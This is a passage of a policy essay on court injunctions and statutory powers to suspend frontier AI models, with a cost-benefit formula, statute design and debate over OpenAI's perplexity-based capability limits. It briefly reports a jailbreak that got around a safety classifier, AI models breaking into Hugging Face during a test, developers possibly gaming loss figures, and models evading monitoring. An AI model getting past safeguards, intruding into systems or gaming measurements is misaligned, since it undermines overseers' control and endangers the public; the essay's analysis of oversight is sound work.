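The campaign groups face a higher barrier. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter a threat to its mission and did not do so only to prepare a lawsuit. Public Citizen and the others may be able to show this. The companies will reply that an organisation such as The Alliance for Secure AI, another plaintiff, exists to work on AI risks and so has diverted nothing. California's attorney general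 could bring the same case without proving any loss, and would also benefit from the presumption of public harm.

In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, partly because the men had not shown a credible threat. The campaign groups are in a stronger position than those plaintiffs because the AI companies' leaders say their own products might not be safe, whereas the collider's physicists had published reasons why it was.

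### Whether a judge could write and supervise the order

An injunction must describe what it forbids clearly enough for the company to obey it, since disobedience can bring fines or jail for contempt of court. "New model" is too vague, because developers constantly adjust existing models, and a version with one added safety classifier might count as new. A ban on recursive self-improvement could cover an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in a training program. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) refers to systems that "Proliferate Bioweapons and Cyberattacks", a narrower category than all new models, but someone would still have to decide which models fall into it.

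A judge could avoid some of this by setting measurable limits, such as a cap on the computing power for a training run. But developers can improve a model after training, and a court would have little basis for choosing one number over another. Florida's proposal leaves the standard to a third party. The judge would have to choose that third party, and OpenAI would need a way to challenge the third party's decisions.

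Checking compliance would also be difficult, as it is with Ireland's restrictions on training Grok. Courts have solved similar problems by appointing experts. In the Microsoft antitrust case, a three-person technical committee had access to the company's source code and monitored its compliance for years. That arrangement followed a full trial, an appeal and a settlement with the Justice Department. A county judge in Florida would have to design a similar system before trial, probably over OpenAI's objections and without a regulator's help.

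## Whether suspension suits the most capable models

If Florida wins its injunction, a county judge will have to decide what makes an AI model safe enough to develop. A legislature could instead give that job to a regulator, along with the power to suspend frontier models already in use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something like this on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's newest models offline.

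### The case for a power to suspend

Amodei wanted independent testers to examine frontier models for four dangers, which Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. He wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" if the tests showed unacceptable risks, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that he also wanted the government to be able to reverse a deployment, which means suspending a model that people already use.

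Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to models that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Companies that broke the rules would pay civil penalties tied to their worldwide revenue, and repeat offenders would pay more.

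Few companies are that large, which is one reason suspension may suit frontier models better than most products. Most of these models are also hosted, so an order to one company can stop a model everywhere. Unlike recalled magnet sets, a hosted model leaves no copies in people's homes.

Some of the possible harms, such as the spread of a virus, also cannot be undone, whereas customers who lose a chatbot for a fortnight can catch up on their work. The usual alternative, letting victims sue afterwards, deters a company only up to the value of its assets, and a pandemic could cost far more than any company owns. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but not enough to ensure safety, although he thinks Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

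A suspension also gives the company an immediate reason to repair its product. A suspended company loses revenue every day, whereas Italy did not fine OpenAI until more than a year and a half after the suspension. Anthropic had a new safety classifier ready within three weeks of the June order. The R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, answers that all software has weaknesses and that patching them is routine. On that view, the government rarely needs the leverage a suspension provides. It needs that leverage most when a company denies that its product needs repair, but the company may be right.

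### The case against

R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. An inspector can check a machine's serial number and visit the building where the buyer keeps it. An AI provider has only an account form, which has no field for nationality, and an internet address, which a VPN can disguise. Even if the provider could identify every foreigner, an American customer could pass the model's answers on to them.

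This is a good objection to an order that tries to separate some users from others. It does not apply to an order that switches a model off, because the provider can cut off all access at its own servers. But if the government can stop a few foreign spies only by cutting off everyone, it has to take into account what everyone else loses.

That loss will grow as organisations come to rely on frontier models. A bank that had spent a year building its systems around a model could not replace it quickly, because another model may respond differently to the same instructions and the bank would have to test everything again. Supporters of suspension can reply that a regulator should therefore act soon after release, before people depend on the model.

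R Street also expects foreign governments to see the June order as a reason to develop their own models or find suppliers outside the United States. A statute with published limits would reassure them more than an order sent by letter, but it would still let Washington switch off a service they use.

Opponents also fear favouritism, including the possibility that the government will use suspension to punish a company it dislikes. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that "politically unfavored actors" could end up withdrawing models to satisfy officials. Supporters of a suspension power can answer that the Commerce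 Department published no criteria for its order, and that a proper statute would include them. Published criteria would make a vindictive order easier to challenge, though an official could still choose which company to investigate first.

In the other, a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would draw this accusation, and it did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. Anthropic's size thresholds partly answer this, since they exempt small companies. But mandatory testing would be harder for a large developer of open-weight models than for Anthropic, because that developer cannot withdraw a model if the tests miss something.

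### How quickly other models catch up

Rivals limit how long a suspension can be useful. If Epoch AI is right that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, suspending the leading hosted model could keep its abilities from becoming widely available for about that long, unless another company offers a comparable hosted model sooner.

That estimate is an average over many tasks, so the lag for a particular ability can be much longer or shorter. If Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 were right, there was no lag on the tasks in Amazon's report. The lag behind Mythos 5 at finding new and difficult flaws was probably longer, but nobody appears to have published a figure.

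An open-weight model is also more useful to an attacker than a hosted model of the same ability, because nobody can enforce its safeguards. A suspension therefore helps mainly if people use the time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to find.

### A test for a suspension

A simple formula brings these arguments together:

Net benefit per week = e(1 − r)H − L

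H is the expected weekly harm from misuse of the model if it stayed online. e is the share of harmful use that the order stops, and r is the share of this stopped use that moves to equivalent systems. L is what legitimate users lose each week after they switch to the best alternative they can find.

The numbers below are invented. They suppose that H is $100 million, L is $20 million and the order stops 90% of harmful use.

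| | r = 0.95 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the use that the order stops | $90 million | $90 million |
| Harm that moves to other systems | $85.5 million | $18 million |
| Harm prevented | $4.5 million | $72 million |
| Loss to legitimate users | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net benefit per week | −$15.5 million | +$52 million |

With these figures, the suspension is worthwhile only if r is below about 0.78. If r stays at 0.95, H would have to exceed $444 million a week to justify the order.

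Anthropic and the government differed mainly over r and H. They had little reason to argue about e, because switching the models off stopped nearly everyone from using them. Anthropic thought other models could find the same flaws, which would put r close to 1. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) quotes the company as calling those flaws minor and already known, which would make H small. But if David Sacks was right that the jailbreak unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, r would be close to 0 and H could be very large.

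A model far ahead of its rivals can do more damage, and misusers who lose it have nothing equivalent to turn to. Independent testers could therefore have settled much of the dispute by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken Fable 5 and to its rivals.

H is much harder to estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody can currently tell a weekly chance of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000 with any confidence. For a $1 trillion disaster, a chance of one in 10,000 gives the $100 million in the table. If the chance is really one in 100,000, H falls to $10 million and the suspension does more harm than good even when r is 0.2.

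The formula also shows why a suspension should not last indefinitely. Suppose r starts at 0.2 and rises steadily to 1 over 40 weeks as other developers catch up. With the other numbers unchanged, the weekly benefit disappears after about 29 weeks.

A suspension that fails the weekly test may still be worthwhile if it leads to a repair that the company would not otherwise have made. In the example with r at 0.95, 18 days offline would have a net cost of about $40 million, so the repair would have to prevent more harm than that.

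### Why the most dangerous users are hard to stop

Ordinary users tend to give up when a service disappears, or switch to whatever is convenient. Someone planning a serious attack has a stronger reason to borrow an account, pay for access through an intermediary or run an open-weight model. If the order covers only some countries or users, that motivation lowers e. If the order switches the model off everywhere, nobody can borrow an account, but determined misusers are still more likely than ordinary users to find another model, which raises r.

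Counting the misusers an order stops can therefore make it look much more effective than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of misusers are casual and cause 10% of the harm, while the other 10% are determined and cause 90% of it. An order that stops 90% of the casual group and 20% of the determined group stops 83% of all misusers but prevents only 27% of the harm.

One of the main worries about frontier models, however, is that they might help people who are determined to do serious harm but don't know how. Such people may be unable to remove a model's safeguards or run it on rented hardware, at least until someone offers them a simple service that does both. A suspension is therefore more likely to stop them than to stop a foreign intelligence agency.

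### What a suspension leaves running

A product suspension normally leaves the developer's own staff free to use the model. Axios quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as warning that unreleased models can be misused inside the company or leak to adversaries. A model withdrawn after release carries the same risks. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's research exemption covers that. A suspension might even let the company move computing power from serving customers to internal work.

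The developer could also use the suspended model to help build its successor. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Such a wait restricts a use that a product suspension still allows, and it takes nothing away from customers.

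Suspension also doesn't stop someone who has stolen a model's weights, because the thief can run the model after the developer has switched off its own servers. The weights therefore have to be secured beforehand. Landymore reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment work. A developer also can't recall weights it has deliberately published, because others can run their own copies, although a regulator can still act against companies that host them.

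### Narrower tools

A regulator can often reduce the danger from a model without taking it away from everyone. One way is to limit access to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This keeps the model available to people who can use it for defence and makes it harder for others to reach. But someone has to choose the users, and large companies will qualify more easily than independent researchers. Attackers may also steal a vetted user's account.

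Another option is to switch off one capability. Fable 5 already passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so in June 2026 the government could have asked Anthropic to send all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 while experts examined the jailbreak. Most customers would have kept Fable 5 for other work. But this approach relies on classifiers, and Amazon's researchers had just found a way around one. A broad block is harder to evade than a narrow one, but it stops more legitimate work. Masnick reports that some users already thought Fable 5 sent them to the older model too often.

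Monitoring can help when blocking fails to stop misuse. Anthropic required customers of its new models to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. Some large companies were unwilling because they did not want their data or source code stored elsewhere.

The government could also require a licence before release. Like OpenAI's staged release in June, a licence avoids interrupting anyone's work. But it delays every model, including the harmless ones, and testers will miss some flaws that the public finds within days. Toner warned that tests and approvals tied to a release could easily be rushed. She would rather have the most capable models inside each company assessed regularly, perhaps every quarter, which would also cover models the company never releases.

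The Trump administration considered a 90-day review of frontier models before its June executive order, but R Street reports that the administration cut this to 30 days after industry leaders objected. The review was officially voluntary, but Thierer concluded after the suspension of Fable 5 that it was "not voluntary at all", because a company that declines to take part now knows what the government can do.

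Restricting security work for a few days would probably have been the best response to the weakness that Amazon reported, because it would have disrupted legitimate users much less than the full suspension did. A full suspension makes more sense if the dangerous ability is involved in everything the model does, or if nobody can yet tell how far a weakness extends.

### What a fair statute would contain

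| Part of the statute | What it could require | What it would guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A specific danger above a published level | Orders against a company the government dislikes |
| Evidence | A written finding by an independent evaluator, which the company can see | Orders based on an untested warning |
| Hearing | A chance to reply first or, in an emergency, within a few days, followed by court review | Mistakes that the company could have corrected |
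| Time limit | Expiry after a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless the regulator justifies an extension | Orders that last "until further notice" |
| Exit conditions | Written repairs that someone can test and that relate to the danger | Demands for unrelated concessions |

The trigger for suspension is the hardest part to write. Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ operations can decide which models a law covers, but it is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its AI Act, the first stage of training used 90–99% of the computing power, and using more usually produced a better model. Much of a model's ability now comes from other methods, such as training it on another model's answers or teaching it to reason in later stages. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 with about a third as many operations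 as Anthropic's threshold.

A better trigger would be a test result, such as a model's success in breaking into well-defended systems. The regulator should also have to compare the model with others available to the public, since a suspension can be pointless if people can do the same harm with another model. But if a model could never be suspended while it had an equally dangerous rival, the regulator could suspend neither of them. The statute should therefore let the regulator suspend all the equally dangerous models together, after taking into account the much larger loss to users.

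The evidence for suspending a model could be biased. Under Anthropic's framework, each developer would hire its own independent evaluator, which would give the evaluator a reason to please the developer. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the evaluator and charging the developer. Some evidence will also be secret, especially if it concerns a foreign intelligence service. A judge could examine it in private, but the developer should still receive a summary detailed enough to let it respond.

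Short suspensions need a special rule on appeals, because a lawsuit like Legion LegalTech's can end as soon as the product returns. Congress could allow a court to rule on a suspension after it has ended, so that everyone would at least know what the government may do next time.

Congress would also have to decide what to leave to the states. Anthropic opposes overriding state law unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework. Keeping state law in force would preserve protection if the federal regulator did nothing, but it could also let one state's order shut a model down nationwide if the developer could not reliably separate that state's users from the rest.

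### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits before their models become too capable to control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people) becomes relative to humans. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The limits would apply whether or not a model had customers, so they would cover the internal use that a product suspension misses.

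OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model consistently gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 in this example. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict a very large amount of text.

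Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but identified three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises the drawbacks.

The first problem with a limit based on loss is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. Such a limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

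Developers could also cheat by adjusting the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

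The figures for the OpenAI models are persuasive, and outside research suggests how much progress a perplexity limit might miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (margin of error 35% to 75%). If closed models behaved similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

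Perplexity would not have helped in June 2026, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same pretraining loss and the government's complaint was about the safeguards that distinguished them. Kaplan also wants developers to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would be more useful to a regulator deciding whether to suspend a product, although none would reveal a particular jailbreak.

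OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement among rivals could also lead to more antitrust claims like the one four developers already face. Kaplan says each company would adopt the limits individually. That may be legally safer, but it doesn't assure any company that the others will comply.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing AI development but calls halting it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement, because he thinks making superintelligence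 safe will take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, suspending individual products would do little to reduce the danger that worries him most, because developers could keep building more capable models while the products were offline.
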